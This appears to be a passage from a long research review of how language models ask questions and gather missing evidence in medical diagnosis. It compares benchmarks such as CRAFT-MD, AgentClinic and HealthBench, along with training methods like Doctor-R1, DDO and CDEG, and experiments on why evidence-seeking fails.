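The best confidence step had the model write out its reasons, rate its confidence on a five-point scale, and average three attempts. It recovered about half of the accuracy lost to missing information. The paper's headline gain of 22.3% is relative to the basic expert, which is why it is larger than the eight points in the table. Writing out the reasons also improved the questions. In one example, the model noted that the patient had listed her medicines but had not mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine.

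The models in this experiment are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method has lasted better. MedClarify, for example, took some of its test cases from MediQ.

### What a better prompt can do

A more detailed prompt might succeed where a minimal one failed. Thawinwisan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Their minimal prompt told the model to interview a patient, ask one question at a time, and finish when appropriate. The detailed prompt set out the order of a medical interview, from the present complaint and related symptoms to past illnesses, treatment, family history, smoking and alcohol. They ran each prompt with and without the model's internal reasoning. Six volunteers without medical training played the patients, and three doctors marked which facts each version had asked for.

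| Share of relevant facts collected | Detailed prompt, reasoning on | Detailed prompt, reasoning off | Minimal prompt, reasoning on | Minimal prompt, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | 72% | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| Present complaint | 79% | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| Past medical history | 93% | 36% | 54% | 46% |
| Family history | 98% | 7% | 59% | 21% |

With the detailed prompt, reasoning made almost no difference to questions about the present complaint but a very large difference to questions about later topics. Each interview stopped after 15 turns, a limit the chatbot was not told about, and without reasoning it seldom got as far as the patient's family. Reasoning may have helped it move on at the right time, though the researchers did not examine the reasoning itself. Longer interviews might have narrowed the gap.

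The study measured how complete the history was but did not ask the chatbots for a diagnosis. A more complete history does not necessarily lead to a more accurate diagnosis. In a comparison reported in *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the models tested (67%) but covered only 30% of the relevant facts, a smaller share than most of the others.

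### Training the model itself

Lai and colleagues wanted a model that asks good questions without step-by-step control from outside. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the prompt study, on up to 100,000 patients simulated by another language model.

After every turn, another language model scores Doctor-R1's reply on eight qualities, including safety, sound reasoning, empathy and how well it gathers information. An unsafe reply gets −1 whatever its other merits, so a kind manner cannot make up for dangerous advice. A reply with faulty reasoning or false medical statements gets −0.75. The final diagnosis earns 1 if it is right, 0.5 if it is partly right and 0 if it is wrong. Training compares several possible replies to the same conversation and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Doctor-R1 also stores its most successful exchanges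 and looks up similar ones for each new patient.

The training raised diagnostic accuracy from 49% to 60% on MAQuE, a set of simulated consultations. A version trained without turn-by-turn scores reached only 52%, so most of the gain came from rewarding the conversation as well as the final diagnosis. On HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, the score for seeking context rose from 16 to 26 out of 100, still below the 38 that GPT-5 scored without this training.

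It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from asking better questions. Doctor-R1's coverage of the relevant facts on MAQuE rose by only five points, while its score on MedQA, where the model doesn't need to ask for information, rose by about 20. The training seems to have improved the model's medical reasoning in general, which would have raised its accuracy even if its questions had stayed the same.

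In *DDO*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) train asking and diagnosing separately, which makes the two contributions easier to distinguish. For diagnosis, a language model judges whether each disease on a fixed list is plausible, and the system uses the probability the model gives to the answer "true". They trained a small add-on for this step on consultation records cut short at different points, so that it learned to favour the recorded diagnosis on partial evidence.

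A second, much smaller network learns which symptoms to ask about. Training rewards it for choosing symptoms that are common in the patient's true disease or present in the record, for moving the true disease up the ranking, and for reaching a correct final diagnosis. It proposes several symptoms at each turn, and a language model picks one.

The table shows the results on three collections of Chinese consultation records, using a 14-billion-parameter language model and about ten questions per patient.

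| Collection | Possible diseases | Symptoms per record | Accuracy before asking | Accuracy after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXY | 5 | 4.7 | 66% | 94% |
| GMD | 12 | 5.6 | 68% | 80% |
| CMD | 27 | 17.9 | 65% | 69% |

Without DDO's training, the same language model gained at most six points from asking ten questions. In tests of DDO with a smaller language model, the method of choosing questions mattered more on DXY, where letting the language model choose them by itself lowered the score by ten points and removing the diagnostic add-on lowered it by one. The add-on mattered more on CMD, which has a longer list of diseases. Removing it there lowered the score by nine points, compared with three when the language model chose the questions by itself. HAIformer, a specialised system that does not use a language model, beat DDO on GMD and CMD with fewer than four questions per patient.

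The simulated patient inflates the DXY result. When DDO asks about a symptom that is not in the record, the patient program answers from the true diagnosis, giving yes if the symptom is typical of that disease and no if it is uncommon. An average DXY record holds fewer than five symptoms, including those the patient mentioned at the start, so at least half of the ten answers must come from this rule and describe a typical case of the correct disease. The gain was smallest on CMD, which has the fullest records, although CMD is also harder because it covers more diseases.

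### Learning which evidence decided the case

A reward for the right diagnosis does not show which findings led to it. In *CDEG*, Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for these findings by running a diagnostic agent four times on each of 573 hospital admissions and comparing each failed run with the most similar successful run on the same patient.

They then tested the findings one at a time. When a finding, such as a scan result, appeared only in the successful run, they added it to the evidence from the failed run and asked another language model which of the two diagnoses fitted better. They kept the finding only if it made the model switch to the correct diagnosis, regardless of which diagnosis they listed first. They also tested findings that both runs had obtained, by pointing them out to the model, and findings from the failed run that might count against changing the diagnosis.

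The surviving findings go into a network that links each one to a diagnosis and to the test that reveals it. For a new patient, CDEG compares the evidence gathered so far with this network. It may then prompt the agent to order a missing test or reconsider a result it already has. The agent's language model needs no retraining.

Without CDEG, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly diagnosed 41.5% of 200 new admissions. Dai and colleagues examined its 117 wrong diagnoses. In 59 the agent had not obtained the decisive evidence, in 44 it had the evidence but did not use it properly, and in 14 the evidence conflicted. Prompts to order tests raised accuracy to 43.5%, prompts to reconsider results raised it to 47.5%, and the two together raised it to 53%.

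Across four language models, the average gain was 7.6 percentage points on the hospital cases and 8.9 on 107 cases from AgentClinic, a separate test built from exam questions. With Claude Sonnet 5 on the hospital cases, however, simply showing the agent similar successful runs worked slightly better than CDEG (63% against 61%). On average, agents using CDEG misdiagnosed about 18% of the hospital cases that the plain agents had diagnosed correctly. Some of those reversals may be chance, since the same agent can reach different diagnoses when it repeats a case. A more fundamental limitation is that a language model judged which findings were decisive, and doctors might have chosen others.

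*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar test to the patient at hand. It removes or alters a group of findings and measures how far the probability of the current diagnosis falls.

The fault-finding system by Marozzo and Liò looks for evidence against its leading diagnosis and does so without training. One component interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis. Another keeps a list of rival causes and makes its own diagnosis from the same conversation. A third names an observation that would weaken the leading diagnosis. If the two diagnoses differ, the system asks a question that would distinguish them. If they agree, it looks for a rival cause it has not yet challenged and asks about that. REFINE also checks a diagnosis for gaps in the evidence, and one role in Microsoft's MAI-DxO proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

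Marozzo and Liò tested their system on 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults from internet forums. A grader gave its final diagnoses an average of 79.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 for a model that reasoned and asked questions without this structure, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Without the component that challenges the leading diagnosis, the score fell to 74.0. The system often listed the correct cause, or something close to it, but chose another. Always choosing the best cause on its list would have raised the score to 89.2.

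### Who answered the questions

All of these training methods need finished cases, because the designers can reward a question only if they already have the diagnosis and the rest of the record. This favours questions that somebody has asked before, and it leaves out much of the burden of asking. CDEG, for instance, will prompt for any test that the simulated hospital offers, regardless of its price or risk.

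The gains for MediQ, Doctor-R1, DDO and CDEG all come from conversations in which a program supplied the answers. CDEG's hospital cases and MedRIA's consultations involved real patients, but the systems received only what earlier doctors had written down. A question that might have worried or confused the patient had no effect on the answer. The prompt study used human volunteers, who were told to keep to a script and answer "unknown" when it did not cover a question.

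Marozzo and Liò let ten people bring their own problems. The participants rated the investigating system higher than a direct answer for trust (4.5 against 2.9 out of 5) but lower for saving time (3.0 against 4.8). All ten had technical training and brought technical problems, and the ratings measured their opinions of the answers, not whether the diagnoses were right.

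## How much worse are models when the information is incomplete?

Researchers use two experimental designs to measure how much worse models perform with incomplete information. In one, they show a model part of a case and ask for a diagnosis without letting it find out more. In the other, they give it the opening complaint and make it gather the rest. Both designs test how well the model reasons from limited facts, but the second also tests whether it obtains the right ones.

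### Models shown part of a case

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 case vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model received the findings in stages as it listed the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham.

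"Failure" here means any answer that was not completely correct. The Manual's questions ask the reader to select all the options that apply, and medical students marked the models' answers against its key. A list of diseases failed if it left out a single correct disease or included a single incorrect one. On the study's measure of the proportion correct, differential questions scored only about 21 percentage points below final-diagnosis questions. If every failed list had scored zero, the gap would have been at least 70 points, so many of the failed lists must have been largely right. Omitting a disease can still be dangerous if it is, say, an aortic dissection, but the failure rate does not distinguish that mistake from a trivial one.

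The 80% failure rate and the 90% success rate also come from different tasks. Naming one disease is easier than reproducing a whole list, however much the model knows about the patient. Rao and colleagues did not ask for a single diagnosis at the start or a full list at the end, so comparing the two figures does not show how much missing information worsens performance.

The models also couldn't ask for more information. They were asked to choose tests, but they received the next batch of findings even if they chose badly. The headline result therefore shows that models often give imperfect lists of possible diagnoses early in a case, but not how well they can get the missing information. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores, and used public vignettes that the models may have seen in training, which could have raised them. They did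 not test doctors, so it is unknown how many doctors would have earned full credit.

The study's summary measure, the PrIME-LLM score, combines accuracy on the four stages and on a fifth group of miscellaneous questions. It plots the five accuracies on a radar chart and divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With the accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the chart, this works out as:

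PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) ÷ 5

The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, while their ordinary accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. The scores are lower and more spread out mostly because the measure multiplies accuracies in pairs, so a model with 80% in every category scores 0.64. Both measures rank the models in almost the same order. Rao and colleagues wanted the score to reward balance, but it does not do so reliably. A model with 100% in three neighbouring categories and 50% in the other two scores 0.65, slightly more than a model with 80% in all five.

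*Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues, 2024) is older and much smaller, but it gives a more direct measure because it asked the same question with less and then more information. It tested ChatGPT (GPT-4) on 30 vignettes of mostly common conditions. ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis in 23 cases (76.6%) from the history alone, and in 28 (93.3%) with the examination findings and test results added.

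Even this gap partly reflects how the answers were scored. ChatGPT missed seven cases from the history. In two of them, meningitis and cellulitis, it did not give a single most likely diagnosis in five attempts, and the researchers counted that as a miss. The meningitis history contained only a headache and a fever, so declining to choose was arguably the better response. In another missed case, an ear infection, the history did not mention the ear.

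### Models that have to gather the case

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient and another language model checks its diagnosis. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and smaller open models on 2,000 vignettes, most of them from MedQA. They also had each model diagnose from the patient's opening description alone, and from a finished conversation rewritten as one paragraph.

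| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct, choosing from four options | Correct, with no options |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own conversation, rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Its own conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

By asking questions, GPT-4 recovered a little over a third of the accuracy it lost when it had only the opening description. Tidying up the conversation raised accuracy by four percentage points when GPT-4 was given answer options and barely changed it otherwise, so most of the remaining loss probably came from facts that never came up in the conversation. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's conversations about skin disease found that 71% contained a complete relevant history, and only 53% contained enough information for them to identify a single most likely diagnosis.

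The set-up may have hidden some of those facts. Johri and colleagues told the models to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but did not mention physical examinations or tests, which often determine the answer to an exam case. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery board questions and also found that accuracy fell in conversation. Accuracy improved when the researchers added a separate program that gave structured access to clinical data.

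In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), the model playing the doctor can question a simulated patient and order examinations and tests from a "measurement" program. It has 20 turns before it must give a diagnosis. On 215 cases built from exam questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 62.1% of the time, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 4.5%. On cases from real hospital records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was again the most accurate, at 42.9%.

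Schmidgall and colleagues report that when a model had to gather the patient's information itself, its accuracy could drop to less than a tenth of what it achieved on the original exam questions. That comparison exaggerates the effect of having to gather information, because the exam is multiple-choice, while the simulated doctor has to name the disease. They also reviewed a sample of GPT-4's conversations and found that it had uncovered 67% of the relevant facts on average, with 72% when the diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. Missing facts evidently mattered, but the nine-point difference is small enough that reasoning errors may have contributed too.

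Three physicians worked through AgentClinic under the same rules as the models and averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Eight of the 11 models scored within that range, roughly 26% to 83%, so this comparison cannot show whether the models were better or worse than doctors.

The cleanest comparison is in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on the same 468 cases twice, once with complete information and once with only the patient's basic details and main complaint. In the second version, the model could make one request per turn, for the history, the physical examination or a named test, and had to give a diagnosis after at most ten turns. The simulated patient copied its answers word for word from the complete record, so findings were worded the same in both versions. A diagnosis counted as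 correct only if it matched the exact subtype of the disease.

Accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points when the models had to ask for missing information, and every model scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in both versions but dropped from 65.2% to 49.4%. Scores on complete cases did not reliably predict scores on incomplete ones. GPT-4o mini scored 45.5% on complete cases, close to the 47.0% scored by a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. When they had to ask, GPT-4o mini scored 36.5% and the DeepSeek model 23.3%.

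The models rarely gave vaguer diagnoses as they received less information. In many cases, their diagnosis went from exactly right to wrong without first becoming partly correct, which is how a cautious, less specific diagnosis would be scored.

Zhan and colleagues also required three supporting findings for each diagnosis. In the version with requests, the model had to have obtained these findings itself. The share of cases with full support fell by 24.36 percentage points on average, about twice the fall in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full support in 42.5% of cases. In at least 7% of all cases, it therefore reached the right diagnosis without adequate evidence, and a clinician checking the answer would have had trouble telling it from a lucky guess.

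### Why the size of the loss varies

The table lists results that compare complete cases with cases where information was missing or the model had to gather it itself, using the same answer format for both. The last column gives the drop in score as a share of the complete-case score. The row for Zhan and colleagues gives the average across their 15 models.

| Test | Complete case | Incomplete or gathered | Points lost | Relative loss |
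|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuzawa and colleagues, history only | 93.3% | 76.6% | 16.7 | 18% |
| Johri and colleagues, GPT-4, four options | 82.0% | 62.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| Johri and colleagues, GPT-4, no options | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 | 46% |
| Zhan and colleagues, requests | 48.1% | 35.3% | 12.8 | 27% |

Answer options partly make up for missing facts because they list the diseases to consider, and a model with little information about the patient can still rule out the implausible ones. Without options, GPT-4's loss in points grew only slightly, but its relative loss almost doubled. Some exam vignettes also don't give enough detail to identify a single disease without the options, which lowers the score even when the model sees the complete case.

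Incomplete information matters less in easy cases because the patient's history often reveals the diagnosis. Fukuzawa and colleagues used simple cases in which patients had few other illnesses. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, most models that had to ask for information were right more than half the time on exam-style cases, but average accuracy on published case reports was below 35%. Accuracy fell most on neurological cases and on metabolic, kidney and urinary cases. It fell less on heart and lung cases, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to their more standard symptoms and tests.

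The number of turns can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4's accuracy in AgentClinic was 25% with ten turns, 38% with 15 and 52% with 20. The score at ten turns was low partly because the model sometimes gave no diagnosis at all. Accuracy then fell to 48% with 25 turns and 43% with 30, perhaps because the longer conversation was harder to use. A model can learn more in ten turns in the test by Zhan and colleagues, where a single request can ask for the history of the present illness, than in an ordinary conversation, where it has to think of the individual questions.

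The choice of simulated patient also affects accuracy. Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed only the model playing the patient. Accuracy was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. The GPT-3.5 patient tended to repeat the question back, while the GPT-4 patient more often volunteered a new detail. In CRAFT-MD, the patient program gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time, and most of its incomplete answers came after the doctor asked several questions at once. Differences of a few points between tests may therefore be due more to the patient program than to the doctor.

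### Asking for context in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures whether a model asks for missing information at all. The model writes one reply to each of 5,000 health conversations, which all end with a message from the user. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains how the doctors' marking criteria produce a score. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the maximum possible total, and any negative result becomes zero.

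"Context seeking" is one of seven themes in the test. Its conversations leave out important clinical details, and a good reply notices this and asks for them. In one emergency example, though, the user's patient has drug-resistant tuberculosis and falling oxygen levels, and the criteria reward a reply that doesn't ask for unnecessary context. The conversation ends with the model's reply, so nobody answers its questions. A high score therefore shows that a model recognises when information is missing, but not that it would reach a better diagnosis if it were given that information.

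Few developers publish the context-seeking score separately. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a Chinese medical model, gives the model's context-seeking score as 55.8 out of 100, the highest in the developer's own comparison. Ravichandran and colleagues list 62 under "context seeking" for their company's assistant, DR. INFO, on the 1,000 hardest conversations. That figure appears in a table of HealthBench's broader qualities, where the matching category is "context awareness", so it probably measures something wider than context seeking. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the leading models when HealthBench came out did worst on tasks involving health data, such as interpreting structured records, rather than on context seeking.

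Overall scores for more recent models have not risen steadily with each release. On the hardest conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues report 46 for GPT-5, 40 for GPT-5.1 and 42 for GPT-5.2. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically tied at the top, with scores from 61 to 63. Kimi K3 scored six points below Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 three points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol one point below GPT-5.5. These scores combine context seeking with accuracy, completeness and other qualities, so they do not show whether the newer models asked for context less often.

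### Is the gap closing?

Newer models diagnose better from both incomplete and complete information, so the performance gap between the two can stay the same. Zhan and colleagues found this pattern when they tested two generations of Qwen models at three similar sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Qwen2.5, complete case | Qwen2.5, requests | Qwen3, complete case | Qwen3, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
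| 7–8 billion | 37.0% | 23.3% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
| 14 billion | 42.5% | 34.0% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| 32 billion | 49.4% | 39.1% | 59.4% | 48.3% |

When the models had to ask for information, accuracy rose by nine to 16 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. That made Qwen3 about as accurate when it had to ask as Qwen2.5 had been with complete information. Yet the gap between having complete information and having to ask for it did not shrink at any model size, and at 14 billion parameters it grew from about nine points to 13. Johri and colleagues found that the gap widened more when Mistral updated its 7-billion-parameter model. With answer options, accuracy rose by 19.6 points on complete vignettes but by only 9.5 in conversation, so the gap roughly doubled.

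CRAFT-MD, AgentClinic and the study by Zhan and colleagues tested no models newer than mid-2025, so they cannot show how much worse the models of late 2026 do when information is incomplete. The newer models are much more capable, which could narrow the gap or could again raise scores with both complete and incomplete information without narrowing it.

Developers report that newer models are better at asking questions. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a successor to Baichuan-M2 that its developer trained on simulated patients, with separate rewards for questioning, ordering tests and diagnosing. On ScanBench, a test the company also designed, the model scored 74.9 out of 100 for clinical inquiry and 74.4 for diagnosis, ahead of GPT-5.2 and a human expert baseline on both.

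OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, with replies from older models and from physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than the older models or the physicians did. As in HealthBench, the panel judged written replies to conversations, so the comparison does not measure how accurate a diagnosis would be after the patient answers.

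## Where does the search for evidence go wrong?

A system that has to gather the facts itself can go wrong at four steps. It may ask for the wrong information, learn nothing new from the request, misread the result, or fail to change its diagnosis in response. The final score doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and a lucky guess can hide all of them. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model only the opening information from the multiple-choice MediQ cases and no chance to ask questions. It still chose the right answer 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the source of the cases.

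### One model, three views of the same case

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tests the same model under three conditions to find which step fails. In "fullsight", the model diagnoses from the whole case. In "foresight", it starts from the opening complaint and makes one request at a time. A fresh call to the model then diagnoses from the complaint and whatever facts those requests returned. In "hindsight", the model reads every fact in the case, but not the correct diagnosis, and ranks the six most useful facts. A fresh call then diagnoses from the complaint and only the first few facts on that ranking.

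According to the paper's main text, the study used GPT-5.5, but the appendix shows that DeepSeek V3.2 made the requests, ranked the facts and gave the diagnoses. GPT-5.5 only judged whether a diagnosis matched the correct one.

Ling began with 320 cases from exam questions, dermatology and journal case reports. DeepSeek diagnosed 190 of them correctly when given full information. Ling removed nine of those for quality problems or too few facts, leaving 181.

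| Requests made or facts shown | Correct when asking | Correct with facts picked in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The last row is doubtful because, according to the appendix, the 181-case run ended at six requests. A separate run took 140 of the cases to twelve requests and gave 47.9% and 77.1%, which supports the same conclusion.

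The gap of 40 percentage points after three requests may not be typical of language models. Ling also ran four models on the same 59 cases, and the gap was 24 points for GLM 5.2, 20 for DeepSeek, 19 for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Requests that bring back nothing new

DeepSeek made 1,086 requests in the 181 cases. Only 58.7% returned a new fact, while 25.3% returned a fact DeepSeek already had and 16.0% returned nothing. The share that returned a new fact fell from 91% on the first request to 41% on the sixth. On average, DeepSeek had gained about two new facts per case after three requests and three and a half after six.

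The simulator caused some of this waste. It is a simple program that compares the words of a request with those of each fact in the record and releases at most one fact. In one case, a 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger. He had caught it in another player's jersey and could no longer bend the fingertip, which points to a torn tendon. DeepSeek's third request was for the finger's range of motion, but the program returned the tenderness it had already reported. The sixth was for any injuries, and the program returned nothing. When the model requested a blood count, the program returned the patient's blood pressure. The model diagnosed an infected joint. The program had failed to supply the two missing facts even though the model had requested both, yet Ling uses the case to illustrate missed evidence.

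Models also make redundant requests when the simulator is more capable. In *MedAction* (2026), Hsu, Wang and colleagues asked a clinician to rate the tests that three models ordered in 100 rare-disease cases. The clinician, who didn't know which model had ordered each test, judged 36% of the tests from OpenAI's o3-mini redundant, and 49% of those from II-Medical-8B, a small medical model.

After a request that produced no new fact, DeepSeek's next request produced one only 39% of the time. The best next step depended on how the request had failed. After a repeated fact, switching to another kind of request, such as from history to laboratory tests, succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 17% for staying with the same kind. After an empty reply, staying succeeded 65% of the time and switching 28%, possibly because a repeated fact suggests the topic is exhausted, while an empty reply may only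 mean the request needs different wording. Yet DeepSeek switched after 123 of the 149 empty replies it received. Ling did not assign the switches at random, however, so differences between the cases could explain part of this pattern.

To test whether free wording was the problem, Ling replaced it with a fixed menu of 103 things to ask or test for, with the results hidden. In 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu. In the 140 cases that went to twelve requests, accuracy was ten percentage points lower with the menu. The model kept choosing the same entries, and 47% of its menu requests returned a fact it already had, compared with 26% of its free requests.

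The menu prompt may have encouraged repeated requests because it listed the facts obtained so far but not the entries already tried. The free-wording prompt included the outcome of every earlier request. In a lupus case, the model using the menu picked the skin examination three times in a row and got nothing each time, although the record contained a butterfly-shaped rash. It found the rash only when it picked the entry for skin history. The menu did better in a smaller test of 50 cases, where it raised the accuracy of all four models by 2 to 12 points, but they remained 8 to 18 points below their hindsight scores.

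### Choosing the wrong facts

Fruitless requests leave the model with fewer facts, so Ling limited the facts chosen in hindsight to the same number. If three requests had produced two facts in a case, the comparison used only the first two hindsight facts. Accuracy with the hindsight facts fell from 73.5% to 63.0%, still far above the 33.1% the model achieved by asking. The shortage of facts therefore accounts for about ten points of the original 40-point gap, and most of the rest depends on which facts the model had. In 65% of cases, six requests did not obtain the fact ranked first in hindsight.

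In 100 of the cases, Ling separated the choice of facts from their order. The model gave a diagnosis after each of the first six facts, and the table shows its average accuracy over those six diagnoses.

| Facts shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Facts from requests, in the order obtained | 34.3% |
| The same facts, most useful first | 43.7% |
| Hindsight facts, most useful first | 70.3% |
| Hindsight facts, least useful first | 44.3% |

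Reordering the facts obtained through requests raised the average score by 9 points, and replacing them with the hindsight facts raised it by another 27. Some of those 27 points must come from having more facts, since the hindsight set always had six and the requests usually produced fewer. Reversing the order of the hindsight facts lowered the average by 26 points, largely because the average includes the early diagnoses, which the model then had to make without the best facts.

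A different simulator gave a similar result. Ling ran DeepSeek on 200 cases from EviMed, a test in which a language model plays the patient and early turns each yielded about one new fact. After asking questions for three turns, DeepSeek had 2.98 facts on average and was right in 16% of cases. When it was given three facts picked in hindsight, it was right in 36%. The word-matching program therefore cannot fully explain the result.

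In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) built EviMed by splitting 1,000 cases into single facts, so that they could measure a model's coverage, the share of a case's facts that it uncovers. Averaged over the five sources of cases, GPT-5 uncovered 44% of the facts and diagnosed 57% of the cases correctly. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B uncovered 50% of the facts but diagnosed only 22% of the cases correctly. Larger Qwen2.5 models diagnosed more cases correctly but uncovered hardly any more facts.

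Coverage gives every fact the same weight, so the blood pressure of the man who injured his finger would count as much as the accident with the jersey. Long and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may disagree about which facts a diagnosis needs. Coverage is still informative when the model and method are held constant. On the two hardest sets of cases, successful diagnoses had higher coverage than failed ones under every method tested.

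Many of the problems Huang and colleagues used are logic puzzles, for which a computer can work out the smallest set of missing facts that would settle the answer. The models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of these puzzles, or exactly the right three facts in more than 20% of the puzzles that needed three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly.

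In the puzzles, a poor first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually getting enough information was then within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question. This is more encouraging than Ling's record of repeated failures, though the puzzles have a fixed list of things to ask about and a program that always interprets the question correctly.

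Order matters more in the medical part of the test, which uses decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination. Models that gathered every necessary finding but in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers than those that followed the tree, whereas in Ling's experiment a bad order mostly delayed the correct diagnosis.

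### When a new fact does not correct the diagnosis

Getting a useful fact often doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis. In Ling's 181 cases, DeepSeek received a new fact 330 times while its diagnosis was wrong, and the diagnosis stayed wrong 272 of those times. Many of those facts were of little use, but the diagnosis also stayed wrong in 15 of the 38 instances when the new fact was the one ranked first in hindsight.

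In 33 cases, Ling then gave the model either a highly ranked fact that its requests had missed or a comparison fact from the same record, and repeated this at five stages of the search. The top-ranked fact corrected between 39% and 48% of the wrong diagnoses, and the comparison fact between 3% and 9%. The average advantage over the comparison fact was 39 percentage points for the top-ranked fact, 25 for the second and 10 for the third. Inserting the top-ranked fact early rather than late made no clear difference.

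An earlier version of the test, with 114 cases, found a much weaker effect. The top-ranked fact corrected 16.7% of the wrong diagnoses, and the comparison fact corrected 5.3%. Ling keeps the two results separate and does not explain the difference. In both versions, most of the wrong diagnoses stayed wrong even with the top-ranked fact.

A breakdown of the 114 cases suggests one reason. In 53 of them, the opening complaint and the top-ranked fact were enough for a correct diagnosis. When the model also had the facts from its first three requests, it diagnosed only 18 of those 53 cases correctly. The less useful facts seem to have misled it. It could not have been sticking to an earlier answer, because each diagnosis came from a new call that did not include the previous diagnosis. Ling made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

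Models can also misread a relevant fact. In one case, a 50-year-old man with Valley fever, a fungal lung infection, had been coughing for two months. DeepSeek reached the correct diagnosis in all five attempts when Ling added a biopsy result that showed the fungus, and again when Ling added that the man had been hiking near Phoenix. When Ling instead added a positive result from a stain used to detect fungi, the model diagnosed a different fungal infection all five times.

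New evidence can shift a model's probabilities substantially without making the correct diagnosis more likely. Ling asked DeepSeek to assign probabilities to a fixed list of diagnoses before and after it received new facts. The overall size of the shift was similar for the first three hindsight facts and the first three requests, but the hindsight facts raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.08 for the requests. In a man with silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaled dust, the requests revealed that he had no fever or cough and that exertion made his breathlessness worse. The probabilities shifted sharply, but the probability of silicosis fell slightly. Individual shifts like this one are unreliable, however, because the top diagnosis changed 38% to 53% of the time when Ling repeated the question with identical evidence.

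Hsu and colleagues describe similar failures in MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, which misdiagnosed 155 of the 222 cases they examined. They sort its failures into three kinds, which often occurred together:

- It ordered tests that had no clear connection to the diagnoses it was considering.
- It held on to its first diagnosis despite contrary results, or jumped between unrelated diagnoses.
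- It lost track of which tests it had ordered, what they had shown and what was still uncertain.

The first two correspond to failures that Ling measured, but the experiment could not fully detect the third because every diagnosis started from a clean list of the facts obtained so far. A system that has to work from its own long conversation may therefore do worse.

Some of the errors that Dai and colleagues examined also came from missing evidence, and others from poor use of it. Telling the agent to reconsider its reasoning before it answered did not reliably help. On their hospital cases, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by 5.5 points but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 7.

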